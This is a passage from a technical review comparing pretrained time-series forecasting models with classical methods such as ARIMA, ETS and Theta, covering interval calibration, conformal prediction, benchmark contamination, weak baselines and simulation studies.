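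The pretrained models became overconfident when they had to build a long forecast by feeding their own forecasts back in. For example, a model might forecast a random walk 25 steps at a time, where each step has a standard deviation of 1. To reach step 100, it treats its forecast for step 75 as an observation, so it gives step 100 a standard deviation of √25 = 5. The correct standard deviation is √100 = 10, so the model's 80% interval covers only 48% of outcomes.

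Feeding back many random draws, as DeepAR does, carries the uncertainty forward. Adler and colleagues found this better calibrated than continuing the forecast from each quantile, though it can take more computation. Forecasting in longer blocks also helped. TimesFM-3 forecasts the whole horizon at once, so it has no forecasts to feed back, but its average coverage in the simulation still fell from 79% over the first 12 steps to 76% over steps 25 to 48, while ARIMA's fell from 76% to 72%.

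Much larger failures are possible. In *Evaluating Accuracy and Probabilistic Reliability of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models*, Michael, Symeonides and Trihinas forecast vehicle counts at a Romanian road junction second by second. Ten seconds ahead, the 80% intervals of TimesFM and Moirai 2.0 were almost perfectly calibrated. At 1,800 seconds, they covered about 7% and 24% of outcomes respectively, while Chronos-2 and TiRex stayed within 6 percentage points of the target. The recording was long enough for only two forecasts of that length, so it is weak evidence for ranking the models, but the failures were large enough to justify measuring coverage at the horizon in use.

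### Errors that cancel

Prediction intervals can have the correct coverage on average and still be wrong at the times that matter most. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* compares 14 pretrained models on 55 data sets. The average calibration error was 40% larger when measured separately at each step ahead than when all the steps were pooled.

Calibration errors also depended on the predicted value. When a small version of Moirai predicted pollution peaks, 27% of outcomes fell below its 10% quantile. When a small Chronos model predicted traffic congestion, 29% of speeds were above its 90% quantile. Both models' forecasts were too extreme in these cases, but opposite errors elsewhere made their average calibration look good. A city that issues pollution warnings should therefore check coverage on days when the forecast is high.

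### Conformal adjustment

*Conformal prediction* sets the width of an interval from a forecaster's actual errors, without assuming a normal distribution. It works with any forecasting method. Stocker, Małgorzewicz and colleagues (2025), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting*, describe the basic version:

1. Fit the forecaster to the earlier part of the history.
2. Forecast the later part, the *calibration data*, and record the n absolute errors.
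3. For an interval with coverage 1 − α, sort the errors and take the one in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. Call it Q.
4. Forecast the new value and report the interval ŷ ± Q.

With 19 calibration errors and a target of 80%, Q is the 16th smallest error. If that error is 12 units, the interval is the forecast plus or minus 12 units. A 95% interval needs at least 19 errors, because with fewer the required rank is higher than the number of errors. For forecasts a year ahead, the calibration errors must also come from forecasts made a year ahead.

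The guarantee rests on *exchangeability*, meaning that every ordering of the data is equally probable. This is a weaker condition than independence with a fixed distribution, as *Conformal Prediction Algorithms for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) notes. If it holds for the 19 old errors and the new one, the new error is equally likely to take any of the 20 ranks, so it is among the 16 smallest with probability at least 16/20, or 80%. This is true even for a poor forecaster, although its intervals will be wide. The probability is an average over all cases, so conformal adjustment does not guarantee 80% coverage on days with high forecasts.

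Time series are not exchangeable, but mild dependence has little effect on coverage. Stocker and colleagues simulated series of 900 values and used 300 each for fitting, calibration and testing. The basic method's coverage stayed very close to the 90% target on three processes whose overall behaviour did not change. When the mean rose by one standard deviation of the noise at the start of the test period, coverage fell to about 84% because the calibration errors came from before the shift and were too small.

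*Adaptive conformal inference* responds to such changes by adjusting the level after every outcome:

α(t + 1) = α(t) + γ·(α − miss(t))

Here miss(t) is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.2 and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers the level by 0.008, which widens the next interval, and a hit raises it by 0.002. The two balance when one outcome in five is a miss. Adding up the updates over T steps gives

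average miss rate = α + (α(1) − α(T + 1)) / (γT)

The level stays within fixed bounds, so the last term shrinks towards zero and long-run coverage approaches its target even if the series keeps changing. In the simulation with the shifted mean, this method kept coverage near 90%.

However, Liu, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient conformal prediction intervals for time series*, note that average coverage over time differs from coverage at each forecast origin. A method that covered every outcome for 80 days and then missed the next 20 would still have 80% average coverage. A large γ reacts quickly to a shift but makes the widths unstable, while a small one can leave the intervals too narrow for a long time. Feedback is also slow at long horizons, since a forecast for next year cannot be scored until next year.

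Intervals with good coverage can also be wider than necessary. Liu and colleagues compared 343 settings of a more elaborate controller on the same one-step forecasts. All the settings produced intervals that covered between 90.1 and 90.9% of outcomes, against a target of 90%, but their average widths differed. A weighted combination of the settings gave intervals 2% narrower than the standard choice.

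A related correction, *recalibration*, relabels a model's quantiles. If only 84% of past outcomes fell below the stated 90% quantile, the user takes a higher quantile instead. On daily Seattle traffic data, this raised the coverage of Chronos-2's 90% intervals from 77% to 91%. Across models and data sets, recalibration on the earliest fifth of the forecasts cut the pooled calibration error on later ones by 37%. When the calibration forecasts came from random dates instead, the error fell by 67%, which suggests that changes over time removed nearly half of the possible improvement. Recalibration applies the same correction to every forecast, so it left the errors at pollution peaks and in congestion almost unchanged.

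Pretrained forecasters have an advantage when the history is short, because they need no data for fitting and most of the history can go to calibration. Achour, Bouher and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation models for time series forecasting*, found that this made conformal calibration more stable than with statistical models or boosted trees, and that the benefit grew as data became scarcer. If the model saw that history in pretraining, however, its calibration errors may be smaller than its errors on new data, which would make the intervals too narrow.

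## Testing against baselines without contaminated data

A neural forecaster can outperform its baselines without forecasting well if the baselines are weak or if its training data included the outcomes it had to predict. *Contamination*, the presence of test data or closely related data in a model's training data, mainly affects pretrained forecasters, because their developers collect training series from the same public archives that researchers use for tests.

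### The order of a fair test

Someone comparing a network with baselines can proceed as follows:

1. Choose the series by a rule, such as every product in a category, and fix the forecast origins, the horizon and the error measure before making any forecasts. All of them should suit the decision the forecast is for.
2. Calculate the smallest difference in error that this number of origins could reliably detect.
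3. Forecast with the seasonal naive method, ETS, ARIMA, Theta and a combination of the last three, and give each the correct seasonal period.
4. Give every method the same history, and fit and tune it only on data from before each origin.
5. For a pretrained model, use outcomes from after the end of its training data.
6. Report average errors and average ranks, with the uncertainty of each.

The second step needs an estimate of how much the results vary. At each origin, subtract the baseline's error from the network's to get a difference d. If forecasts h days long start every day, neighbouring forecasts overlap, and the average of n differences has a standard error of about

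SE = √( (γ₀ + 2γ₁ + … + 2γₕ₋₁) / n )

Here γ₀ is the variance of d and γₖ is the covariance between differences k origins apart. The *Diebold–Mariano test* divides the average difference by this standard error, and a result beyond about ±2 is significant at the 5% level. The test has an 80% chance of producing such a result when the true difference is about 2.8 standard errors. Halving the detectable difference therefore takes four times as many origins.

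The sixth step uses ranks because one unusual series can distort an average. Moghadasi and Ghaderi collected Danish electricity data that included hydroelectric generation in an area with essentially no hydropower. The series was zero apart from a single reading of 0.000001, so the denominator of MASE was about 10⁻⁹. Two neural models forecast a small positive amount instead of zero, and their MASE on this series was 400 million and 60 million. Those scores raised the two models' averages over the group's 47 series by six orders of magnitude, to roughly 8.5 million and 1.3 million.

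The group's ranking led to the same conclusion with and without the series. With thirteen methods, coming last instead of first on one series out of 47 changes an average rank by only about 0.26. Moghadasi and Ghaderi then excluded any series with fewer than three distinct values in its history, which removed only this one. Ranks have the opposite weakness: a method that wins narrowly on nine series and has a very large error on the tenth still ranks well, so a test should report both.

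### Weak baselines and the developers' answer

In *Evaluating time series foundation model claims* (August 2026), Rob Hyndman, one of the statisticians who devised MASE, criticises much of the evidence for pretrained models. He accepts that these models have changed how organisations produce forecasts, but argues that they have not been shown to be more accurate in general. His main source is Bergmeir's *LLMs and Foundational Models* (2024). Hyndman reports Bergmeir's finding that papers often left out the statistical benchmarks, selected them to suit the result, or implemented them poorly. Some compared their model with a single version of a method whose reputation came from averaging several versions. In an invited talk, *Fundamental limitations of foundational forecasting models* (2024), Bergmeir also argued that training on ever more data does not always help, and that inadequate evaluation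 can hide this.

Bergmeir wrote before Chronos-2, TimesFM-3 and Timestral came out, but researchers still use weak baselines. In September 2026, Michael and colleagues compared six pretrained models with a running average, a random walk with drift and an ARIMA model of fixed order. On hourly Polish electricity data, the best pretrained models had a percentage error of 3.9% twelve hours ahead, compared with 13% for the running average and 14% for ARIMA. A running average forecasts the same demand for the middle of the night as for the evening. ARIMA did no better, so it probably had no daily seasonal terms. The comparison did not include even a seasonal naive forecast, so it provides little evidence about whether the pretrained models are worth using.

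A baseline can also be included but badly run. In *TempusBench*, Goktas, Riaño-Briceño and colleagues (2026) compared 53 methods on 73 data sets that they say are absent from the training data of published models. They tuned every method that had settings to choose. On tasks with a single series to forecast, TiRex won 75% of its comparisons on MASE, while ARIMA and exponential smoothing each won 42%. Theta won 22% and came 52nd, behind the seasonal naive forecast at 30%. But Theta beat the seasonal naive forecast in six of Moghadasi and Ghaderi's seven groups of series, so its poor result in *TempusBench* is more likely due to a fault in its setup, such as a missing seasonal period, than a weakness in the method. None of these three studies included a combination of statistical methods, although combinations made up most of the leading entries in M4.

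Developers have answered the criticism by adopting common benchmarks and declaring what they left out of training. GIFT-Eval supplies a training collection of about 230 billion data points and a separate test set of 177 million, and flags models that may have trained on test data. Shared baselines stop developers from choosing only those that are easy to beat. Hyndman replies that a leaderboard's average hides large differences between kinds of series, and that models may have trained on its data anyway. He recommends rolling-origin tests on the user's own data instead.

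The exclusions also depend on developers recognising the test data. Goktas and colleagues state that every pretrained model assessed on GIFT-Eval, except Moirai 2.0, had test data in its training collection. This is hard to reconcile with the exclusions several developers describe, and outsiders often cannot check either claim. *TS-Arena* (2025) points out that flagging a model for overlap gives no estimate of how much the overlap improved its score.

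### How test data get into training

Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, traced how the developers of 22 published models used 401 data sets. Only about 24 of the data sets (6%) had never been in any model's training data. A comparison of all 22 models could use only those, but a comparison of two models would have more clean data to choose from, because no single model has trained on all of the other 94%.

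*Direct* contamination occurs when the test series itself was in the training data. Lag-Llama and Timer, for instance, were trained on a set of Australian electricity demand data that Chronos and TimesFM were tested on zero-shot. Such overlaps are easy to miss because archives rename and rescale their data. One collection of electricity readings is called ElectricityLoadDiagrams20112014, Electricity or ECL, and Elecdemand is part of the Australian data with its values divided by 1,000.

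Even a small overlap between training and test data may matter. Meyer and colleagues describe an experiment in which GIFT-Eval's creators compared two versions of Moirai, an older one trained on 0.1% of the benchmark's test data and one trained on none of it. At a medium horizon on five-minute traffic data from Seattle, the largest older model had a percentage error of 33%, compared with 85% for the largest clean model. For the smallest models, the errors were 75% and 77%, which fits the idea that larger networks memorise more. However, the two versions' training data also differed in other ways, and the older version did worse on a set of taxi data at the same horizon.

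*Indirect* contamination comes from events that affect many series at once. A model trained on German share prices through 2020 has learned when the pandemic crash happened and what it looked like. It can use this information, which forecasters did not have in February 2020, to predict American share prices for the same months, even if it has never trained on American prices.

Two experiments suggest that this effect can be large. Rodrigo and Ortiz trained models on bus, train and road traffic in Madrid and tested them on the metro, which they had left out of training. The mean absolute error was 248 when the training series continued through the test period, compared with 439 when they stopped before it. This was close to the worst case, because nearly all the training series were correlated with the metro series.

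Meyer and colleagues tested a leak that made up a much smaller share of the training data. They trained a small transformer on 484 series, of which only seven were stock indices, and tested it on the S&P 500 in 2020. The index data ended in December 2019 in one version and ran through 2020 in the other. Over ten random seeds, the version with the later data had an average error of 190 points up to the start of May, compared with 217 for the other, a gap of about three standard errors. For the rest of the year, the average errors were almost identical. The experiment covers one crash and one index, and nobody has measured how much such leaks help the large models in actual use.

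Meyer and colleagues conclude that developers should be free to train on anything, and that test designers must supply new data. Every test outcome should be more recent than the training data of every model in the comparison. Withholding a series is not enough if related series from the same period were in the training data.

Models trained only on synthetic series help test for contamination, because their training data cannot contain the test outcomes. Chronos-2 is almost as accurate when trained this way, so contamination is probably not the main source of its accuracy. However, developers can still adjust a synthetic data generator until models trained on its output do well on a particular benchmark.

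### A test on data from 2026

Moghadasi and Ghaderi tried to build the kind of test that Meyer and colleagues had asked for. They forecast 2,254 series from 1 January 2026, using public data that can be downloaded without registering. They compared thirteen methods: four classical, six pretrained, and three trained on each group of series (N-BEATS, an LSTM and LightGBM's boosted trees). The horizons were 48 hours, 14 days, 13 weeks and 8 months. The table shows the best mean MASE from each family, with the seasonal naive forecast listed separately.

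| Group | Series | Seasonal naive | Best classical | Best trained on the group | Best pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia views, daily | 500 | 1.080 | 0.928 (ARIMA) | 0.870 (N-BEATS) | 0.689 (TimesFM-3) |
| Wikipedia views, weekly | 500 | 1.642 | 1.499 (Theta) | 1.202 (LSTM) | 1.073 (TimesFM-3) |
| Wikipedia views, monthly | 500 | 0.822 | 0.746 (Theta) | 0.786 (LSTM) | 0.620 (Chronos-2) |
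| Weather, hourly | 300 | 1.359 | 1.191 (ARIMA) | 1.093 (N-BEATS) | 1.043 (Chronos-2) |
| Air quality, hourly | 379 | 1.142 | 1.024 (ARIMA) | 0.903 (N-BEATS) | 0.895 (Chronos-2) |
| Danish electricity, hourly | 46 | 1.443 | 1.045 (Theta) | 1.227 (N-BEATS) | 1.155 (Chronos-2) |
| Exchange rates, daily | 29 | 2.405 | 2.405 (seasonal naive) | 2.539 (N-BEATS) | 2.390 (Chronos-2) |

Pretrained models ranked first in five of the seven groups, with errors 12 to 28% below those of the best classical method. Theta ranked first on electricity, but its lead over six other methods was not statistically significant. On exchange rates, there were no statistically significant differences among the methods, including the seasonal naive forecast. Chronos-2 led there by 0.6%, across only 29 series.

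The advantage of pretraining looks smaller when the comparison is with a network trained on the group itself. On air quality, Chronos-2's error was 13% below ARIMA's but only 1% below N-BEATS's, and on weather it was 5% below N-BEATS's. With hundreds of related series available, most of the improvement over classical methods on these two groups came from learning across series, which does not require pretraining.

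The gains were largest on Wikipedia page views. Neither seasonality nor noise explained where the pretrained models did well, although Moghadasi and Ghaderi had expected them to. Familiarity with the type of data was a better explanation. The TimesFM models, trained mostly on page views, ranked on average 0.53 places better than the Chronos models on Wikipedia series, but only 0.09 places better elsewhere. Both families forecast the same series, so the difficulty of the series cannot explain this difference.

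Exposure to Wikipedia data probably explains only part of the gain, however. On daily views, Chronos-2's error was also 21% lower than ARIMA's, compared with 26% for TimesFM-3, though Chronos-2 may have been trained on similar data. The gain was largest in the weekly comparison, where the classical methods could not model an annual cycle. Moghadasi and Ghaderi set the seasonal period to one week because a yearly period needed too much memory.

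Moghadasi and Ghaderi state that every model they tested came out before 1 January 2026, but TimesFM-3 was released the following August. Its documented training data end in 2023, so direct contamination is unlikely, but its release date does not rule it out. The main result does not depend on TimesFM-3, because its predecessor, TimesFM 2.5, came out in September 2025 and also beat every classical method on the same five groups.

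A bigger limitation is that the test uses a single forecast origin. The 46 electricity series all come from one country and cover the same two days, so they are far from 46 independent trials. Repeating the test from other dates could change the result for this group in either direction.

### Private series and later data

A company's own records are unlikely to have been in a public model's training data. Toner, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models on Cloud Data*, tested six pretrained models on data about requests to Huawei's cloud service. The data were public, but none of the models had been trained on them. The 50 series came from four data centres and were recorded every five minutes, with strong daily cycles and large spikes. The seasonal naive forecast beat all six models in every data centre and at every horizon. In one data centre,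 96 steps ahead, it had a MASE of 1.40, compared with 2.40 for TTM and 5.06 for TimesFM. The best pretrained model, VisionTS, scored 1.71, and its forecasts were often nearly identical to the seasonal naive ones.

The models clearly failed here, but they were early models tested in difficult conditions. Toner and colleagues used the smallest Chronos and a small Moirai, and gave each model at most 520 past values. A day has 288 five-minute steps, so the models had less than two daily cycles to infer the pattern from, while the seasonal naive forecast had the correct period built in. Several current models accept thousands of past values. The practical lesson is to give a pretrained model several complete cycles and still run the seasonal naive forecast for comparison.

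The results for household electricity use are less clear. In *How Foundational are Foundation Models for Time Series Forecasting?*, Karaouli, Coquenet and colleagues (2025) recorded one home's daily consumption over two years. A network with fewer than 50,000 weights, trained only on this home, forecast 128 days from the previous 128 with a mean absolute error of 4.28. A fine-tuned TimesFM with 500 million weights scored 4.49. They take this as evidence for small dedicated models. But in their zero-shot tests, TiRex had an error of 3.78 with the same history and horizon, which is better than either if the test days were the same. They ran no statistical baselines, and two years of data contain few separate periods of 128 days.

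*Zero-shot time-series foundation models against the Khepri v1.5 baselines* (Nicolaysen, 2026) shows how hard it is to get enough uncontaminated data. Nicolaysen forecast carbon intensity, the emissions per kilowatt-hour of electricity, 96 hours ahead in nine Norwegian and Swedish zones. The design and analysis were registered before any forecasts were made with the pretrained models. One test used 361 daily origins in 2025, which might overlap with the models' training data. The other used 14 origins starting on 16 October 2026, the day after Timestral's release. The table shows mean absolute percentage errors.

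| Method | 2025, 361 origins | After release, 14 origins |
|---|---|---|
| Timestral, 209 million weights | 6.21 | 8.01 |
| Timestral, 5 million weights | 6.25 | 8.42 |
| Chronos-2 | 6.40 | 8.49 |
| Boosted trees | 7.35 | 9.22 |
| Seasonal ARIMA | 7.56 | 9.33 |
| *Smallest reliably detectable difference* | *0.41* | *2.99* |

The pretrained models were clearly more accurate in 2025. Their advantage was about as large after the release, so there is no sign of contamination. But Nicolaysen had calculated beforehand that 14 forecast origins would reliably reveal only differences of about 3 percentage points or more, and so reported the later result as "not determined". The 14 forecasts overlap and cover only 17 days. By Nicolaysen's formula, detecting a difference of 1.3 points would take about 44 daily origins, or six weeks.

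The baselines could also have been stronger. For the 2025 test, Nicolaysen estimated the ARIMA model's parameters once, from data ending in 2023, and kept its form fixed, while the pretrained models received the latest 8,192 hours of data at every forecast origin. Refitting the ARIMA model during the year might have narrowed the gap. The comparison did not include Theta or exponential smoothing.

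### Live benchmarks

A live benchmark avoids contamination by collecting forecasts before the outcomes occur. It also keeps adding new forecast origins, so its results become more reliable over time.

*Impermanent* (Garza, Rosillo and colleagues, 2026) applies this to activity on the software site GitHub. It covers hourly, daily, weekly and monthly forecasts of counts such as new issues and code changes for 400 popular projects. The table shows results up to 12 February 2026. The last column shows each method's MASE divided by that of a forecast that is always zero.

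| Method | Mean rank on MASE, of 11 methods | Median MASE relative to zero forecast |
|---|---|---|
| TiRex | 2.94 | 0.76 |
| TimesFM 2.5 | 2.98 | 0.61 |
| Moirai 2.0 | 3.03 | 0.79 |
| Chronos-2 | 3.34 | 0.79 |
| Seasonal naive | 5.39 | 1.27 |
| Theta | 5.84 | 1.52 |
| Exponential smoothing, automatic | 7.12 | 2.80 |
| ARIMA, automatic | 7.84 | 3.16 |

The four pretrained models again lead by a wide margin, this time against proper automatic baselines. However, the classical methods typically did worse than a forecast of zero, which suggests that many of the series are mostly zeros. On such series, MASE favours median forecasts over the means that ARIMA and exponential smoothing produce. The ranks based on quantile forecasts are a fairer guide. On those ranks, TimesFM 2.5 is still far ahead, with a mean rank of 2.0, but the other three pretrained models are at 4.2 to 4.3, closer to ARIMA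 at 5.8. This early snapshot also covers only a few forecast origins at each frequency.

*TS-Arena* describes a live benchmark with 186 energy series, including electricity demand, generation and prices from Germany, Finland and the United States. Each round stops accepting forecasts before the next value arrives. The published results for 2025 come from a reconstruction of that year, in which each model entered only after its release. These results cover more than 5,000 rounds, far more than any other test described here.

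The benchmark rates models with *Elo scores*, as chess does for players. The scores are based on which of two models had the lower error in each round that both entered. Chronos-2 scored 1,289 and the seasonal naive forecast scored 922. On the usual chess scale, that gap means Chronos-2 would have the lower error in about 89% of their rounds. Average MASE is a less reliable comparison because the models entered at different times of year. TiRex averaged 0.68 over 3,319 rounds, while Chronos-2 averaged 0.73 over only the 1,488 rounds after its release in October, so the difference may partly reflect a time of year that was harder to forecast.

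The weakness of *TS-Arena* is its baselines. Its *Models* page lists only four, all naive forecasts or simple averages. All the pretrained models except two versions of VisionTS++ beat these. But the seasonal naive forecast is easy to beat on energy data, as Theta's much lower error on the Danish electricity series shows. Anyone can compare the models with stronger baselines, because TS-Arena publishes the histories, outcomes and forecasts from its live rounds every quarter, starting with the first quarter of 2026.

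## Correct specification, short histories and pretrained models

Simulated series also provide test data that no model has trained on, and the researcher knows which model is correct for them. In *Foundation or Formula?* (October 2026), Ebrahim and El-Kotory used such series to compare correctly specified classical methods with TimesFM-3, which was pretrained on many other series. The classical methods forecast better only when the history was long enough to estimate their parameters well.

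### Nine known processes

Ebrahim and El-Kotory generated 200 series from each of nine processes at each of four lengths (24, 48, 96 and 200 observations), for a total of 36 scenarios and 7,200 series. Each method forecast the next 12 steps. TimesFM-3 received only the raw history, while the classical methods also received the true seasonal period.

| Process | Behaviour | Correct classical family |
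|---|---|---|
| Autoregression | Keeps 70% of each deviation from the mean at the next step | ARIMA |
| Autoregression with an error term | The same idea, with part of the last error carried over | ARIMA |
| Drifting ARIMA | Persistent changes around an upward drift | ARIMA |
| Seasonal ARIMA | A yearly pattern that shifts over time | ARIMA |
| Seasonal ETS | A level, slope and yearly pattern that adapt gradually | ETS |
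| Level with a break | One jump of ten noise standard deviations | None |
| Logistic growth | An S-shaped rise from 20 towards 200 | None |
| Intermittent demand | Zero in 70% of periods | None |
| Autoregression with changing volatility | Calm and turbulent periods | ARIMA, for the mean only |

They fixed the processes, methods and tests on 8 September 2026, before making any forecasts, and wrote down five hypotheses. One was that the correct classical family would beat TimesFM-3, by the widest margin on the shortest series. None of the five held without qualification, and with 24 observations TimesFM-3 beat the correct classical family.

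### Correct models and estimable models

A model is *correct* if its form matches the process that produced the data, and *estimable* if the available data determine its parameters well enough to be useful. The two seasonal processes show the difference. The table gives each method's average MASE.

| Process | Observations | Seasonal naive | ETS, automatic | ARIMA, automatic | TimesFM-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
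| Seasonal ETS | 24 | 1.14 | 3.03 | 1.57 | 1.15 |
| | 48 | 1.11 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| | 96 | 1.08 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| | 200 | 1.04 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| Seasonal ARIMA | 24 | 1.03 | 3.60 | 2.28 | 1.32 |
| | 48 | 1.02 | 1.72 | 1.01 | 1.30 |
| | 96 | 1.01 | 2.41 | 0.89 | 1.12 |
| | 200 | 1.05 | 1.09 | 0.89 | 1.16 |

On 200 series generated by an ETS process, automatic ETS had 2.7 times the error of the seasonal naive forecast when it was fitted to 24 observations, or two seasonal cycles. The software selected a non-seasonal model for all 200 series, so the error did not come from overfitting a seasonal one. With 48 observations, it selected a seasonal model for all 200.

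The selection rule explains the switch. Automatic ETS picks the form with the lowest AICc, the version of the AIC corrected for small samples. For k parameters, n observations and a sum of squared errors S, it is

AICc = n·ln(S/n) + 2k + 2k(k + 1)/(n − k − 1)

A full seasonal ETS model for monthly data has about 17 parameters: three smoothing parameters, a starting level and slope, 11 free seasonal factors and the noise variance. The simplest ETS model has three. With 24 observations, the seasonal model is chosen over the simplest one only if it reduces S by a factor of more than 200. With 48 observations, a factor of 2.7 is enough.

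In *Fitting models to short time series*, a post on his blog Hyndsight, Rob Hyndman ran automatic ARIMA on the 144 real series from the first M competition with fewer than 20 observations. It chose models with at most one parameter for 127 of them. Hyndman rejects the common rule that ARIMA needs at least 30 observations, because the number needed depends on the noise and on how many parameters the model has. Hyndman and Kostenko (2007), in *Minimum Sample Size requirements for Seasonal Forecasting Models*, note that the minimum amount of data does not ensure an adequate estimate of seasonality.

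The seasonal naive forecast avoids the problem because it uses the known period and estimates no parameters. TimesFM-3 also fits no parameters to the new series, which is probably why it lost so little accuracy on the shortest ones.

With four or more cycles, the correct model was clearly better on the seasonal ARIMA data. Automatic ARIMA's error was 21 to 24% below that of TimesFM-3, and even the seasonal naive forecast beat TimesFM-3 at every length. When Ebrahim and El-Kotory gave TimesFM-3 the month of the year as sine and cosine covariates, its error rose in seven of the eight seasonal scenarios. This is evidence against one possible explanation, that TimesFM-3 did worse because it did not know the period.

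More data does not make a method accurate if its form is wrong for the series. Theta estimates one fixed seasonal pattern from the whole history, but the pattern in the seasonal ARIMA data keeps shifting. Theta's error (MASE) on those data rose from 1.94 with 48 observations to 4.16 with 200.

### What it costs to choose a model

Forecasters rarely know how many lags and error terms the right ARIMA model has. To measure what that knowledge is worth, Ebrahim and El-Kotory added a version of ARIMA that received the true orders and only had to estimate the coefficients. On the plain autoregression with 24 observations, the results were as follows:

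| Method | MASE |
|---|---|
| ARIMA with the true orders | 1.351 |
| TimesFM-3 | 1.417 |
| ARIMA, automatic | 1.485 |

ARIMA was about 5% more accurate than TimesFM-3 when its orders were known. Having to choose the orders raised its error by 10%, which made it less accurate than TimesFM-3. Across the three non-seasonal ARIMA processes at this length, the increase in error ranged from 10 to 14%.

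ARIMA with the true orders beat TimesFM-3 in 15 of the 16 ARIMA scenarios, so TimesFM-3 had not learned to do better than the correct model. One of the 16, the seasonal process with 24 observations, tells us little, because 156 of the 200 fits did not converge. The formula for this process shows why. If w(t) is the change from a year earlier, then

w(t) = 0.6·w(t − 1) + 0.5·w(t − 12) − 0.3·w(t − 13) + e(t)

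Two years of monthly data give 12 yearly changes, and no two of them are 12 months apart, so they contain almost no information about the coefficient of 0.5, even for someone who knows it belongs in the model.

Estimating even a single coefficient can also make forecasts worse. *Forecasting* cites a proof that when a shock to an autoregressive series takes more than two years to fade by half, a random walk tends to forecast the series better than an autoregression with an estimated coefficient. So does an autoregression with its coefficient fixed at a value that gives a half-life of five years, about 0.989 for monthly data.

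*To Explain or to Predict?* (2011) makes the same point about regression, where leaving out an input that affects the outcome can improve forecasts if its effect is small or the sample is short. As a rough rule, estimating each coefficient from n observations adds 1/n of the noise variance to the forecast error, so an input that contributes 1% as much variance as the noise is worth including only with more than about 100 observations.

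### Worst cases

Ebrahim and El-Kotory divided each method's average MASE in a scenario by the lowest average MASE in that scenario, so the best method has a ratio of 1. The last column leaves out the two scenarios with only two seasonal cycles.

| Method | Median ratio | Worst ratio | Worst without two-cycle scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 | 1.01 | 1.31 | 1.31 |
| ARIMA, automatic | 1.03 | 2.22 | 1.62 |
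| Combination of Theta, ETS and ARIMA | 1.11 | 3.00 | 2.08 |
| ETS, automatic | 1.19 | 3.50 | 2.72 |
| Theta | 1.25 | 4.69 | 4.69 |
| Seasonal naive | 1.20 | 5.65 | 5.65 |

TimesFM-3 had the lowest error in 16 of the 36 scenarios. It was significantly better than automatic ARIMA in 11 scenarios and significantly worse in nine. Its main strength was that it never failed badly, which matters more to a business with thousands of varied series and nobody to check them than to an analyst who can study one series and identify a good model.

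The other four pretrained models did not share this strength. Their worst ratios were 2.18 for TimesFM 2.5, 2.24 for TiRex, 2.75 for Chronos-2 and 3.06 for Chronos-Bolt, all about as bad as ARIMA's or worse.

The gap between TimesFM-3 and ARIMA also depends on the seasonal naive forecast, which is the benchmark in the two-cycle scenarios. A later version of the simulation drew random parameters for each series and required the classical methods to test for seasonality instead of giving them the period. The worst ratios were then almost equal, at 1.55 for TimesFM-3 and 1.58 for ARIMA.

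ARIMA's ratio fell in its worst scenario because the best method there became much less accurate, while ARIMA's own MASE stayed at 2.30. The seasonality test needs at least three cycles, so with 24 monthly observations it treated every series as non-seasonal. The seasonal naive forecast then had no period to use, and its MASE on the seasonal ARIMA data rose from 1.09 to 4.26. The original comparison is therefore more relevant to a user who knows that the data are monthly, and this one to a user who does not know the period.

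### After a break

In the break process, the level jumps 70% of the way through the history, and a good method should forecast from the new level. ETS was the best classical method at every history length. TimesFM-3's error was 5% higher than that of ETS with 24 observations, 5% lower with 48, 4% lower with 96 and 2% higher with 200.

Exponential smoothing doesn't need the break to be specified, because the old level soon has little effect on its forecasts. With 24 observations, about seven come after the jump, so if the smoothing parameter is 0.5, all the observations before the jump have a combined weight below 1%. Theta did much worse at this length, with a MASE of 1.33 against 0.77 for ETS, probably because its long-run trend line turns a single jump into a lasting slope.

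*Generalisation Bounds of Zero-Shot Economic Forecasting using Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) argues that zero-shot forecasting is most useful when conditions change rapidly or data are scarce. The simulation supports the claim about scarce data better than the claim about rapid change. After the break, TimesFM-3 had a clear advantage in its narrower intervals but not in its point forecasts.

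### Longer horizons and plateaus

Ebrahim and El-Kotory also regenerated the nine processes with 48 future values each. The first three columns show each method's worst ratio to the best method across all processes except logistic growth. The last column shows the average MASE over all 48 steps for logistic growth with 200 observations, where the series has almost levelled off before the forecast begins.

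| Method | Steps 1–12 | Steps 13–24 | Steps 25–48 | MASE on the plateau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 | 1.31 | 1.39 | 1.80 | 8.37 |
| TimesFM 2.5 | 1.42 | 1.59 | 1.77 | 12.22 |
| Chronos-2 | 2.94 | 2.71 | 3.33 | 5.30 |
| ARIMA, automatic | 2.11 | 1.60 | 1.41 | 2.51 |
| Seasonal naive | 1.66 | 1.88 | 1.87 | 1.11 |

Beyond two years of monthly steps, ARIMA's largest gap from the best method was smaller than TimesFM-3's, although TimesFM-3 was still slightly closer to the best method in the median scenario.

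The pretrained models failed much more clearly on the plateau. The series stayed near 200, but by step 48 the average forecast had fallen to 146 for Chronos-2, 128 for TimesFM-3 and 98 for TimesFM 2.5. The seasonal naive forecast was by far the most accurate method in the table. Because this process has no seasonality, that forecast repeated the last value.

Ebrahim and El-Kotory could not establish the cause of the decline, but another study found a tendency that would produce one. In *Foundations without Fundamentals*, Ghoroghchian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested Chronos-2, Moirai and Toto on 28 kinds of simple artificial series. On trends and cycles, all three models' forecasts leaned towards the historical mean. On a measure for which 0.5 means no lean, Toto scored 0.66, Chronos-2 0.69 and Moirai 0.80. The logistic series spends most of its history near the bottom of the curve, so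 its mean is only about 66. A lean towards that mean would pull the forecasts down from the plateau.

The models also underestimated exponential growth. Fine-tuning Chronos-2 on exponential series cut its percentage error on them by more than half, so the network can represent such growth. But fine-tuning it on all 28 kinds of series at once improved its forecasts only marginally. Ghoroghchian and colleagues did not test TimesFM-3, so their explanation for its decline remains a guess. Comparing a long forecast with the recent level takes little effort and would have exposed the error.

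### Monthly series from M4

Real series mix trend, seasonality and noise in ways that nine processes cannot reproduce. Ebrahim and El-Kotory therefore forecast the official 18-month test period for 1,000 monthly series from the M4 competition. They chose only series with at least 120 training observations, and half of the chosen series had more than 281.

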